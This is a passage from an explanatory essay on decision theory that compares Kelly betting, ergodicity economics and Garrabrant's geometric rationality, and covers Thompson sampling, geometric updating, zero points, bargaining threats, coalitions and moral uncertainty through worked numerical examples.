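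Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, grants that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with a 14 percent advantage, from a starting sum of 1,000. With full Kelly stakes, the median final sum was 17,269 and the worst was 18, while 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the starting sum. Halving the stakes raised the number of runs that ended in profit from 870 to 954 and the worst result to 145, but only one run then ended with more than 100 times the starting sum. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) calls the Kelly strategy "rather aggressive".

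The practical success of Kelly betting is weak evidence that everyone should use it. The bettors who become famous are likely to be the ones whose large stakes paid off, and even a fair sample of results would show only what the strategy tends to produce. Whether to prefer those results to the ones from a smaller stake depends on the bettor's values. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) points out that Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics and disputed only the idea that every investor should follow the rule.

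### The argument from time averages

The physicist Ole Peters rejects this appeal to the bettor's values. His paper *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) considers a coin toss that raises a person's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. The arithmetic mean of the two factors, 1.5 and 0.6, is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a toss. The geometric mean is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, so over time wealth typically shrinks by about 5 percent a toss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), which adapts the same example, notes that only one of the four possible sequences of two tosses makes a profit. After 100 tosses, $100 has an expected value of about $13,150 and a median value of 52 cents.

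A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expectation. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, and Peters argues that economists are wrong to treat it as if it were. An expectation averages over all the ways the tosses could go, as though the bettor could pool money with copies of themselves in parallel universes, but a real person lives through only one sequence. Peters therefore recommends maximising the rate at which wealth grows over time.

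That rate depends on how wealth changes. When gains and losses compound, the relevant rate is the growth of the logarithm of wealth, and the advice matches Kelly's. For Peters's coin that means staking a quarter of one's wealth, which produces typical growth of about 0.6 percent a toss. When gains and losses are fixed sums, the relevant rate is the growth of wealth itself, and the advice is to maximise expected wealth, as for Kelly's dollar-a-week gambler. Peters suggests that people who seem to differ in courage may only differ in circumstances. (A betting experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found a shift of this kind, though economists dispute the analysis.)

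Peters acknowledges in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that his time-average formula for compounding wealth is equivalent to Bernoulli's older logarithmic utility. He adds a reason for using the logarithm that makes no reference to psychology.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that expected utility theory doesn't need ergodicity or parallel universes. The theory can rank lotteries that a person faces once. It weighs the possible outcomes in advance, even though only one will happen, as anyone does when deciding under uncertainty. The VNM axioms don't mention time or require anyone to receive the expected utility itself.

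They also offer a counterexample. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A multiplies wealth by 1/1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10 to the power of −200,000. B leaves the person with $10 million more than 99.9 percent of the time, but its rare loss is so extreme that its average growth rate, in powers of ten, is about −19 a round, compared with −3 for A. Someone maximising the average growth rate would therefore choose A and lose almost everything, even though B would almost certainly have made them rich.

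Doctor and colleagues note that similar examples exist for any finite number of rounds, and no one plays forever. This answers a defender of Peters who says that three rounds are too few for a time average to matter. The three-round case counts just as much against logarithmic utility as a universal standard, since a bettor with that utility would also choose A. It doesn't count against expected utility theory, which doesn't require logarithmic utility or any other specific function.

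The two sides still largely disagree. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches* argues that any general theory of choice under uncertainty has to include psychology. Peters and ten other researchers published a response, but *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* argues that they did not answer the criticism. Peters and Alexander Adamou have since published a textbook, in June 2025, that opens with the same coin example, according to the Santa Fe Institute.

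An essay by Oliver Hulme, announced by the Danish research centre DRCMR (2025) and drawing on work with Peters, argues that people who maximise expected utility generally fail to maximise utility over time. Samuelson had already granted the underlying fact. The square-root bettor above will almost surely end up with less utility than a Kelly bettor, and accepts this for the sake of rare, very large gains. The rarity of these gains doesn't show that the bettor has weighed them wrongly.

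*On The Independence Axiom* goes further and presents ergodicity economics as a replacement for expected utility theory that does without the independence axiom. But for bets that compound, maximising growth amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies independence.

### Giving each hypothesis its own money

Garrabrant defends Kelly betting without relying on repeated bets. In the *Geometric Rationality* series, he imagines the bettor acting for two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. With the 60 percent coin, a dollar for the heads-self adds 1.5 times as much to expected wealth as a dollar for the tails-self. Maximising expected wealth therefore means betting everything on heads, which leaves the tails-self with nothing. Garrabrant proposes instead that each self owns a share of the $100 in proportion to its probability. The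 heads-self bets its $60 on heads and the tails-self bets its $40 on tails, so the net bet is $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

An attractive property of this way of betting is that a group can make the same net bet as one person with their combined money and average beliefs. Suppose Alice has $100 and thinks heads has a 60 percent chance, while Bob has $100 and thinks tails has a 90 percent chance. Alice bets $20 on heads and Bob bets $80 on tails, a net bet of $60 on tails. Carol has $200 and thinks Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65 percent chance and also bets $60 on it. If everyone instead put all their money on the side they thought likelier, Alice's and Bob's bets would cancel, while Carol would bet $200 on tails.

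The bets still match after the toss, because the ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's changes by the same factor as the odds Carol should give their hypotheses. If the coin lands heads, Alice has $120 and Bob has $20, a ratio of 6 to 1. Alice gave heads six times the probability that Bob did, so by Bayes' theorem Carol should now think Alice six times as likely to be right. For the next toss Carol bets $8 on heads, which again equals the net bet of the other two.

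The simple division works only if the bettor can take either side at the same odds. Suppose a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the two selves bet separately, the bettor ends with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. Betting on both sides wastes money, so Garrabrant lets the selves choose a bet together by Nash bargaining. Each self's utility is linear in dollars, and the zero point is having no money. The bargain maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it again gives the Kelly stake, now $17.89 on heads. The heads-self still gets $117, but the tails-self gets $82.11 instead of $78.

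Garrabrant's account also explains why someone might bet half the Kelly stake. A bettor with $100 might estimate a 60 percent chance of heads but think the market's 50 percent is equally likely to be right. They can then apply the Kelly rule to $50 using each estimate. This gives a $10 bet at 60 percent and no bet at 50 percent, so the total stake is $10 instead of the full Kelly stake of $20.

The difficulty is the idea that each possible self owns part of the money. When Alice and Bob bargain, both exist and both have to live with the result. Only one of the bettor's possible selves will ever exist, and it isn't obvious that the other can have a claim on the money. Peters objects to expected utility because no one can collect from parallel selves, and Garrabrant similarly says that maximising expected wealth would be fine if the rich self could send money to the poor ones. But someone who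 prefers a 60 percent chance of $200 to a certain $100 thinks the chance is worth the risk and isn't counting on such a transfer.

### From wealth to utility

As long as wealth stays above zero, a Kelly bettor maximises expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. Kelly betting is therefore one of many ways of betting that expected utility theory allows, and is not by itself a reason to abandon the theory.

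The growth theorems don't carry over to utility either. They apply only to quantities that compound, as wealth does when each bet's winnings enlarge the next stake. A pleasant holiday doesn't give the traveller more utility to gamble on the next one. Utility measured from choices between lotteries also reflects the chooser's attitude to risk already. For example, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 because the traveller finds it exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (utility 1) and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam (utility 0). The geometric expectation of that lottery is 1^0.75 × 0^0.25 = 0, so ranking options by geometric expectation would put the lottery below Bangkok and contradict the preference used to assign the utilities.

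Garrabrant's argument doesn't depend on compounding, so he can apply it to utility. If the bettor's utility is roughly logarithmic in wealth, bargaining between the possible selves leads to maximising the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth, which means betting even less than under the Kelly criterion. Garrabrant isn't sure he endorses going that far.

The drawback of the ownership rule is easier to see when the prize can't be divided between the selves, as money can. Suppose the bettor must put the prize in one of two boxes before the 60 percent coin lands, and gets it only if the coin matches the box. Under expected utility theory, the bettor should choose the heads box, which gives a 60 percent chance of winning. The bargain between the selves instead maximises p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, where p is the probability of using the heads box, so the bettor should choose at random and pick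 heads 60 percent of the time. This gives the tails-self a 40 percent chance of the prize, but the overall chance of winning falls by eight percentage points, to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent.

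## What do the recent proposals for geometric rationality claim?

Choosing a box at random lowered the bettor's chance of winning, and its only benefit was fairness between two possible selves. Garrabrant argues that the same kind of randomising is useful when an agent faces a choice repeatedly and can learn from the results. This is part of a broader thesis that Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling (a way of choosing actions while still learning which works best) and, "arguably", Bayesian updating all maximise a geometric expectation. They differ in what they multiply and where the exponents come from.

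| Method | Quantity multiplied | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | Each person's expected utility, measured from the zero point | The probability of being that person |
| Kelly betting | Wealth after each outcome | The probability of that outcome |
| Thompson sampling | The chance of taking the action that each hypothesis recommends | The probability of that hypothesis |
| Bayesian updating | The new probability of each possible world | The old probability of that world |

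The "probability of being that person" comes from a thought experiment in which people choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the affected people they will be. Garrabrant also suspects that evolution has inclined humans towards multiplying, but the closing essay of the series, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, calls the case for this "far from sound".

### Trying each action as often as it might be best

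Suppose a commuter can walk to work through a forest or take a slower road. The commuter thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the forest is safe, which would make it the better route, and a 60 percent chance that it contains wolves. Under Thompson sampling, the commuter picks one of these hypotheses at random, with those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. So there is a 40 percent chance that the commuter walks through the forest.

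To see this as a geometric maximisation, let q be the probability of taking the forest route. If the forest is safe, the commuter has a chance q of choosing the best route, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 − q. The geometric expectation of this chance is

q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.6

This has the same form as the weighted product for splitting $100, so it is largest when q = 0.4. With more actions, the same calculation gives each action a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

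A commuter who maximised expected reward one day at a time might always take the road, and so never find out whether the wolves exist. A common remedy is to act at random on a small, fixed share of days, but the commuter then keeps acting at random long after learning the answer. Reducing that share over time can also fail. In Garrabrant's example, under the mistaken hypothesis, wolves appear only on days whose number is a power of two. A commuter who experiments with probability 1/t on day t has a 29 percent chance of never experimenting on day 2, 4, 8 or any later power of two.

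Thompson sampling does better here. On most days the forest is the best route under both hypotheses, so the commuter takes it. On days when the best route depends on which hypothesis is true, the commuter takes the forest with probability 0.4, and the first safe walk disproves the wolf hypothesis. The chance of avoiding the forest on all of the first ten such days is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Garrabrant sketches a more general proof that the probability of choosing the right action approaches 1 if the true hypothesis starts with a nonzero probability and the best action is better by a clear margin.

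This comparison is somewhat unfair to expected utility theory, because it assumes an agent that looks only one day ahead. An expected-utility maximiser that plans further ahead counts the value of what it might learn, so it can also experiment. Thompson sampling also ignores how much is at stake. If the wolves are real, the commuter still walks into the forest with probability 0.4, and may not survive to use what they learn. Garrabrant sees an advantage in weighting hypotheses by probability alone, because a far-fetched hypothesis then gains no extra influence by predicting an enormous reward. He also accepts that exploring isn't worthwhile when little time is left to use the results.

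*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* presents Thompson sampling as a negotiation between the arms of a slot machine. Each arm has a representative whose bargaining power equals the chance that the arm pays best. The representatives care only about how often the agent picks their arm, not about the money. That assumption produces the right formula, but the essay lists the reason for it as an open question.

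### Updating beliefs by multiplying

Suppose a forecaster gives sunshine a probability of 50 percent, cloud 30 percent and rain 20 percent. If s, c and r are the forecaster's new probabilities, the geometric expectation of the probability given to the true weather is

s^0.5 × c^0.3 × r^0.2

The geometric expectation is largest when the new probabilities equal the old ones, which is sensible if the forecaster has learned nothing. The arithmetic expectation, 0.5s + 0.3c + 0.2r, is largest when the forecaster becomes certain of sunshine. Its maximum also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split sunshine into "sunny and windy" and "sunny and calm", at 25 percent each, cloud becomes the most likely single possibility and receives all the belief. The geometric version still gives sunshine 50 percent in total. Garrabrant calls this resistance to gerrymandering and considers it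 one of the main virtues of multiplying.

Suppose the forecaster learns that it won't rain. Setting the probability of rain, r, to 0 would make the product 0, so Garrabrant gives rain a small probability and shrinks it toward zero. If r is 1 percent, the other 99 percent is split 5 to 3, which gives sunshine 61.9 percent and cloud 37.1 percent. As r approaches zero, these approach 62.5 and 37.5 percent, the same probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives.

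Garrabrant admits that this is a roundabout way to reach a simple rule, but it is more useful for information that doesn't rule out any particular possibility. For example, someone might think there is a 40 percent chance that two friends will both come to a party, a 40 percent chance that neither will, and a 10 percent chance for each friend coming alone. If they learn that the friends are deciding independently, the geometric rule keeps each friend's chance of coming at 50 percent and lowers the chance that both come to 25 percent.

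The connection is elegant but gives little support to multiplying utilities, because expected-utility maximisers also update by Bayes' theorem, and they can multiply probabilities while adding values.

### Saving the world or playing games

Garrabrant also applies Nash bargaining to one person's conflicting wishes. Two thirds of the person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The person could be in any of five equally likely worlds, and an hour of effort achieves twice as much in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. Let pᵢ be the share of time the person would spend saving the world in world i.

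A separate bargain in each world would set every pᵢ to 2/3, which wastes effort where it achieves little. The person can do better by making a single plan for all five worlds before finding out which one is real. If the wish to play games is one component, the plan maximises

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

The best plan is to play games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the other three.

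Garrabrant thinks this is unfair to the wish to play games. Someone who wants to play wants to do so in the world they are actually in, and hours of play in world 1 don't benefit the person in world 5. He therefore replaces the single gaming component with five, each with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − pᵢ. The wish to save the world remains a single component because it concerns all five worlds equally.

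The new plan has a neat solution. Write S for p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. Multiplying a component by a constant doesn't change which plan is best, so we can multiply each gaming utility by 10i. The plan then maximises the geometric mean of fifteen numbers: S, repeated ten times, and 10i(1 − pᵢ) for each of the five worlds. These numbers always add up to

10S + 10(15 − S) = 150

so their arithmetic mean is always 10. The geometric mean can reach 10 only if all fifteen numbers are equal. That requires 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10, which gives

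pᵢ = (i − 1)/i

With these values S is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the first ten numbers match as well.

| Time spent saving the world | Separate bargains | One gaming component | Five gaming components |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| World 2 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| World 3 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| World 4 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| World 5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Total achieved (S) | 10 | 12 | 10 |
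| Average time left for games | 33% | 40% | 46% |

The plan with five gaming components achieves as much as the separate bargains and leaves more time for games. The gains are uneven. In worlds 4 and 5, the person plays less than a third of the time because effort there is so valuable to the part that cares about every world. Garrabrant mentions that one could argue for playing even more, since the parts in other worlds aren't present to enforce the plan.

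The example also shows that the best plan depends on how the components are counted. Dividing a component into identical copies that share its weight doesn't change a product, but dividing it into parts with different utilities, as Garrabrant does here, changes which plan is best. A weighted sum would be the same either way, since adding the five gaming utilities with equal weights gives the original one.

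### Where to add and where to multiply

Garrabrant treats the choice between adding and multiplying as a general choice about where to draw boundaries between clusters of interests. The agent adds within a cluster, so one member can lose everything if another gains more, and multiplies between clusters, which protects each cluster's share. In Nash bargaining, each person is a cluster. We calculate each person's expected utility, which is a sum over the possible outcomes, then multiply the results for different people. The exact definition in Garrabrant's essay *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* has the same structure. It takes the ordinary expected utility for each utility function, then the geometric expectation of those values across utility functions.

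If a cluster is too large, one member can dominate it. Philosophers call a being a "utility monster" if it gains so much from resources that maximising the sum means giving it nearly everything. Similarly, the commuter never enters the forest because one frightening hypothesis outweighs the others in a single sum.

If the clusters are too small, the agent stops maximising anything. Suppose someone has two job offers, worth 9 and 1, and treats each offer as a separate component with a weight proportional to its value. Maximising the product means taking the better job with a probability of only 90 percent. This gives an expected value of 8.2, compared with 9 for always taking the better job. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes an agent with ten components that each want a different resource. If every action yields only one resource, the agent may choose among the ten at random.

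Garrabrant says that the right boundary between clusters depends on context, and that he would draw it differently for parts of himself, his family and his country. This is a serious gap in the proposal, because much of its practical advice comes from the choice of boundary rather than from the instruction to multiply. An agent that puts everything in one cluster is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, while one that gives every option its own cluster chooses at random, even between a good job and a bad one.

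### Weights for any efficient compromise

Geometric utilitarianism, a 2024 proposal, evaluates a group's options by a weighted product of its members' utilities. By its main theorem, if the set of options is convex and bounded and nobody's utility is negative, every point on the Pareto frontier maximizes the weighted geometric mean of utilities for some set of weights. If all the weights and utilities are positive, the maximum is unique.

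With two people, we can find the weights from a straight line. Let (a, b) be a point on the frontier. Because the set is convex, some line mx + ny = ma + nb passes through (a, b) and has no option above it. Along this line, the weighted product behaves as it did for the $100: it is largest where mx makes up the first person's weighted share of the total. If we set that person's weight to

w = ma/(ma + nb)

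then the largest product on the line is at (a, b). Since every option lies on or below the line, no other option has a larger product.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob split the $100 evenly in the earlier square-root case. Their utilities are 50 and √50, and the tangent to the frontier there is x + 2√50 y = 150. Alice's term contributes 50 of the 150, so her weight is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3, the same weights we found earlier.

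The theorem alone gives little guidance on which agreement to choose, because it covers every efficient agreement, including one that gives Alice $99 and Bob $1, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It also allows the weights to differ from one problem to the next. For instance, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution corresponds to a weight of 0.5 for Alice when both people value money linearly, but about 0.45 when Bob's utility is the square root of his money. To use the theorem to choose an agreement, people need some other basis for setting the weights, and they need to set them before they know the answer.

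The additive rule has a matching theorem, but its maximum need not be unique, and its choice can jump, as it did with the $100. Take again the agreements (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), with lotteries between them. As Alice's weight rises past 0.75, the additive rule's choice jumps from (75, 75) to (100, 0). The product rule's choice moves gradually along the edge between those two points, reaching (80, 60) at a weight of 0.8. Another theorem shows that the product rule's chosen utilities change continuously with the weights as long as everyone's weight is positive.

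The outcome can fail to change continuously with the weights when some weights reach zero. Suppose Alice has $100 that only she can use and another $100 that she must divide between Bob and Carol, and everyone values money linearly. If Bob's weight is 0.0006 and Carol's is 0.0004, Bob gets $60 and Carol gets $40. Swapping these tiny weights swaps the payments, so no division at zero weights can make the outcome continuous. One remedy is to set aside a little weight and share it equally among everyone. This avoids the jump, but the result only approximates the one the original weights would give.

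Supporters of geometric utilitarianism also use it to explain why an altruist may spend money on themselves. Someone who gives charity a weight of 0.1 and their own wishes 0.9, and values both linearly, will donate 10 percent of their budget, whereas an additive altruist might have to give away everything. But the donation would stay at 10 percent even if each dollar did a hundred times as much good, because multiplying one factor by a constant doesn't change which split of the budget maximizes the product. An altruist might reasonably want to respond to such a change.

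### Multiplying the goodness of outcomes

A separate proposal ranks lotteries by the geometric expectation of how good their outcomes are overall, rather than multiplying across people or wishes. It assumes that we can already measure this overall goodness. As long as goodness stays above zero, the proposal is a form of expected utility theory, just as Kelly betting is. The measure needs a meaningful zero and, as the Bangkok example showed, can't come from people's choices between lotteries.

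The main attraction of geometric rationality is its caution about extinction. Suppose a gamble has a 51 percent chance of creating a second populated Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the only one. If Earth's value is 1, the arithmetic expectation is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected goodness should accept. Someone who accepts ten such gambles in a row, each staking everything that exists, has about a 0.1 percent chance of having anything left. The geometric expectation is 2^0.51 × 0^0.49 = 0, so a geometric maximiser refuses.

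A similar argument applies to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small payment in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Suppose an agent has 100 units of goodness and could give up 1 unit for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize. Someone who maximises the arithmetic expectation will accept if the prize is worth more than 999 units, whereas a geometric maximiser needs about 2.3 million. If the agent must give up 10 units instead, the arithmetic threshold rises to 9,990 units and the geometric one to a number with 48 digits. No prize would persuade the geometric maximiser to risk all 100 units, but a large enough one would persuade it to risk any smaller amount.

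The same treatment of zero causes trouble because every option with any chance of a zero outcome has a geometric expectation of 0. If extinction has a value of 0, an option with a 1 percent risk of extinction ranks no higher than one with a 99 percent risk. Few real actions have no risk, so nearly all of them would tie. One repair is to choose the option with the lowest probability of a zero outcome and consider everything else only to break ties. But an agent following that rule would give up almost anything to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

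Caution can also conflict with what everyone affected would choose. Suppose only 1,000 people remain. Under one plan, there is a 51 percent chance that they all survive and a 49 percent chance that they all die. Under another, exactly 500 survive, selected at random. Each person has a better chance under the first plan, so people who cared only about their own survival would all vote for it. The geometric expectation is higher under the second. Some people may also prefer the second plan, because it guarantees that humanity continues.

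The geometric expectation is also a poor guide to independent gambles whose results people share. If 1,000 people each stake $100 on a separate toss of Peters's coin and divide the proceeds equally, each will almost certainly end up with between $100 and $110. Yet each toss looks bad when judged alone, because its geometric expectation is about $95. A geometric maximiser can avoid this mistake by evaluating the whole pool, but must then know which other gambles belong in it.

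The most troubling objection concerns people whom the choice can't affect. Suppose a rescuer can save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 25 or nobody. If B other people exist, the geometric rule compares B + 10 with √((B + 25) × B). It favours the certain rescue when B is below 20 and the gamble when B is above 20. The rescuer might therefore need to know whether distant galaxies contain life to make a decision that affects only people nearby. The additive rule favours the gamble whatever B is, because the other people add the same amount to both sides. Defenders can reply that many other utility functions also make background facts matter, and that losing 10 people does seem worse if they are the last 10.

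This dependence undermines the argument about extinction. If there are 25 other planets as good as Earth, a geometric maximiser accepts the 51 percent gamble. A logarithm is nearly a straight line over small changes, so an agent whose choices affect only a small part of the total behaves almost as if it were adding values. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* discusses the same effect for donors. Someone with $100 who wants to maximise the logarithm of a charity's million-dollar fund should bet the whole $100 on the 60 percent coin, because losing it would hardly affect the fund. But if 10,000 such donors bet on the same toss, their combined $1 million is as large as the fund itself. The Kelly stake for the total of $2 million is $400,000, or $40 per donor.

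Garrabrant suggests another way to avoid the problem: an agent could multiply value across possible worlds instead of adding up the value in different places. This again raises the question of where to add and where to multiply.

### Building larger agents from smaller ones

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to construct a complete agent from these ideas and finds several obstacles. One appears when groups bargain with other groups. Suppose Anna and Ben have one partnership, and Cara and Dev have another. Compared with working alone, Anna and Ben each gain 3 from their partnership, while Cara and Dev each gain 1. A joint project could raise everyone's gain to 4, or raise Anna and Ben's gains to 5 each and Cara and Dev's to 3 each.

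If all four people bargain as individuals, the product is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 for the equal plan and 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 for the unequal plan, so they choose the equal plan. If the partnerships bargain as units, each measures its gain from what it already has. The equal plan then gives them gains of 1 and 3, and the unequal plan gives them 2 and 2. The products are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, so they choose the unequal plan. The result depends on how the people organised themselves beforehand, although Garrabrant had hoped that the same rule would work at every scale.

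With three or more parties, it is also unclear what happens if one refuses to join. The others might still cooperate, so each party's fallback depends on which factions would form. The essay avoids this problem by assuming that any refusal leaves everyone working alone.

The essay also discusses whether an agent could combine values by multiplication at every level, with no expected-utility maximisers inside it. The agent's simplest components would count something, such as dollars or paperclips. Goals with an ideal middle value are harder to represent, but multiplying the scores of two opposed components can sometimes produce them. To regulate body temperature, one component could score a temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit as T, and the other could score it as 197.2 − T. The product is largest at 98.6 degrees. This works only between 0 and 197.2 degrees, because outside that range one of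 the scores is negative.

That range is wide enough for a human body, but other goals may have no such safe limits. Even a stock of dollars can fall below its starting level. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant acknowledges that the series isn't a complete framework and asks where the zero points should come from.

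## What must be settled before values can be multiplied?

Garrabrant's question about where zero points should come from matters in practice, because a small change in a zero point can reverse a decision. An agent might have two equally weighted components and two options. Option X gives the components utilities of 9 and 1, and option Y gives them 4 and 2. With both zero points at 0, the product is 9 for X and 8 for Y, so the agent chooses X. Adding the utilities also favors X, by 10 to 6.

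| Change to the second component | Product: X, Y | Sum: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 8 | 10, 6 |
| All its utilities multiplied by 10 | 90, 80 | 19, 24 |
| Zero point raised by 0.5 | 4.5, 6 | 9.5, 5.5 |
| Counted twice | 9, 16 | 11, 8 |
| Counted six times | 9, 256 | 15, 16 |

As before, changing a component's unit can reorder only the sums, while moving its zero point can reorder only the products. Raising the second component's zero point by 0.5 halves its gain from X, from 1 to 0.5, but cuts its gain from Y by only a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. Y then has the larger product, as it would after any rise of more than 0.2.

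Counting a component twice doubles its weight, which can change the result under either rule. In this example, the product switches to favoring Y when the component is counted twice, but the sum switches only when it is counted six times. If the sums had been closer, one extra copy could have reversed their order too.

If the agent can also choose by lottery, then before these changes the product is largest when the agent picks X with a probability of 60 percent. Raising the second component's zero point lowers that probability to 35 percent, and counting the component twice lowers it to about 13 percent.

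### The cost of ignoring units

Maximizing a product ignores the units in which each person's values are measured, which is convenient when the units are arbitrary but can discard information when they are not. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If both value money linearly, the product is largest when they take 50 tokens each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. The split would be the same if Bob's tokens were also worth one cent each and he just described his satisfaction with numbers a billion times larger, so maximizing the product treats larger stakes and larger numbers alike.

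The essay's remedy is to let the two pay each other. Bob then cashes in every token and gives Alice half of the $1 billion, so she gains almost $500 million and he loses nothing. One reader objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The author replied that neither can get anything unless both agree, so both are equally necessary. This remedy requires something that both sides value and can hand over. There may be no such thing to transfer between one person's wish for income and their wish for free time, in which case the information about stakes is still lost.

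### Gains below zero

If we raise the zero points in the first example to 10 and 3, X gives gains of −1 and −2, and Y gives −6 and −1. The products are 2 and 6. An option that gave both components their original utility of 0 would now have gains of −10 and −3. Its product of 30 would beat both X and Y, even though it is worse than either of them for each component. Adding the gains instead gives −3, −7 and −13, which keeps the three options in their original order. Fractional weights can also leave the product undefined, because a negative number has no real square root.

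Nash bargaining avoids this by considering only agreements that leave every party at or above its zero point. This makes sense in a negotiation, because a party can walk away from anything worse. But when a person chooses between their own values, every available option may leave at least one value below zero, and the rule then selects none of them.

Another repair is to set the zero points so low that no option could fall below them. But the product then behaves more and more like a sum. If the zero points lie far below every option, at −M and −N, the options change the gains by only small percentages, and the product ranks them almost exactly as

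u₁/M + u₂/N

would. The agent has to decide how large M should be compared with N, and that ratio is an exchange rate between the components, which multiplying was supposed to make unnecessary. Some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable, because the only continuous rankings that ignore units and cover losses as well as gains are the dictatorships identified in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*.

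### Threats

In a negotiation, the parties may be able to move the zero points themselves. Suppose Alice gains 9 from agreement X and 4 from agreement Y, while Bob gains 1 from X and 2 from Y. The products are 9 for X and 8 for Y, so they agree on X. Bob, who prefers Y, then finds a way to leave Alice 2 units worse off if the talks fail. Alice's gains rise to 11 and 6 because she now has more to lose. The products become 11 and 12, and Bob gets Y without carrying out his threat. Alice can respond by finding a way to leave Bob 1 unit worse off if the talks fail. This makes the products 22 and 18, so the agreement returns to X, but each can now harm the other if the talks fail.

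Threats can also extract money. Suppose Alice acquires an option that she doesn't care about and that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid. If he pays her t dollars to leave it unused, she gains t and he gains 1,000 − t. The product of their gains is largest at t = 500. The pseudonymous author Diffractor gives the same figure for a related bargaining rule in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* and warns that such rules reward people for inventing ever nastier ways to hurt each other.

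Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* extends his theory to cover threats. Each party first commits to a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. Diffractor objects that a party may choose a threat only because it expects the other to give in, and would regret that choice if the talks failed.

Diffractor proposes accepting a disagreement point only if each party's fallback is its best response to the other's. This would rule out Bob's threat if carrying it out left him even slightly worse off. But many pairs of fallbacks usually meet this condition, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. With more than two parties, the result also depends on how the others would group themselves. One reader added that parties would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback. Another suggestion was to use whatever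 happens when talks break down, but nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided.

A single agent can prevent threats between its own values by fixing their zero points in advance. It then needs another reason for choosing those points, because it can't appeal to what would happen if bargaining failed.

### Bargaining as a group

If Carol joins the negotiation with the same utilities as Bob, and all three bargain as individuals, the products are 9 × 1 × 1 = 9 for X and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 for Y, so they agree on Y. If Bob and Carol instead form a union that bargains with Alice as one party of equal weight, the products return to 9 and 8. The outcome is then X, which Bob and Carol both like less, because the product counts their shared preferences once instead of twice.

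In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under their solution, forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everyone agrees, but it can in other situations.

An obvious remedy is to let the union keep its members' combined weight. *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* does something similar in a model where players take turns making proposals. Every player has the same chance to propose, whether or not they have joined a coalition, and the disadvantage disappears in the paper's example.

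Combined weight is not always enough. Write a, b and c for the three people's gains, w₁, w₂ and w₃ for their weights, and W for w₂ + w₃. Then

a^w₁ × b^w₂ × c^w₃ = a^w₁ × (b^(w₂/W) × c^(w₃/W))^W

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of Bob's and Carol's gains. So bargaining in two stages gives the same result as bargaining all at once if the union uses this mean as its score and has weight W. This no longer holds if the union first subtracts the score it could reach without Alice, as Anna and Ben's partnership did when it bargained with Cara and Dev's. The subtraction is reasonable, because a group that can manage alone has its own fallback. The result therefore depends on which groups exist before the bargaining starts.

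### Moral theories as bargainers

Moral uncertainty looks like a good test for the product, because it provides both a list of components and their weights. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right may have some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, work out what would happen if the theories bargained instead of voting.

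In their model, each theory assigns an expected utility to every option, and the person chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

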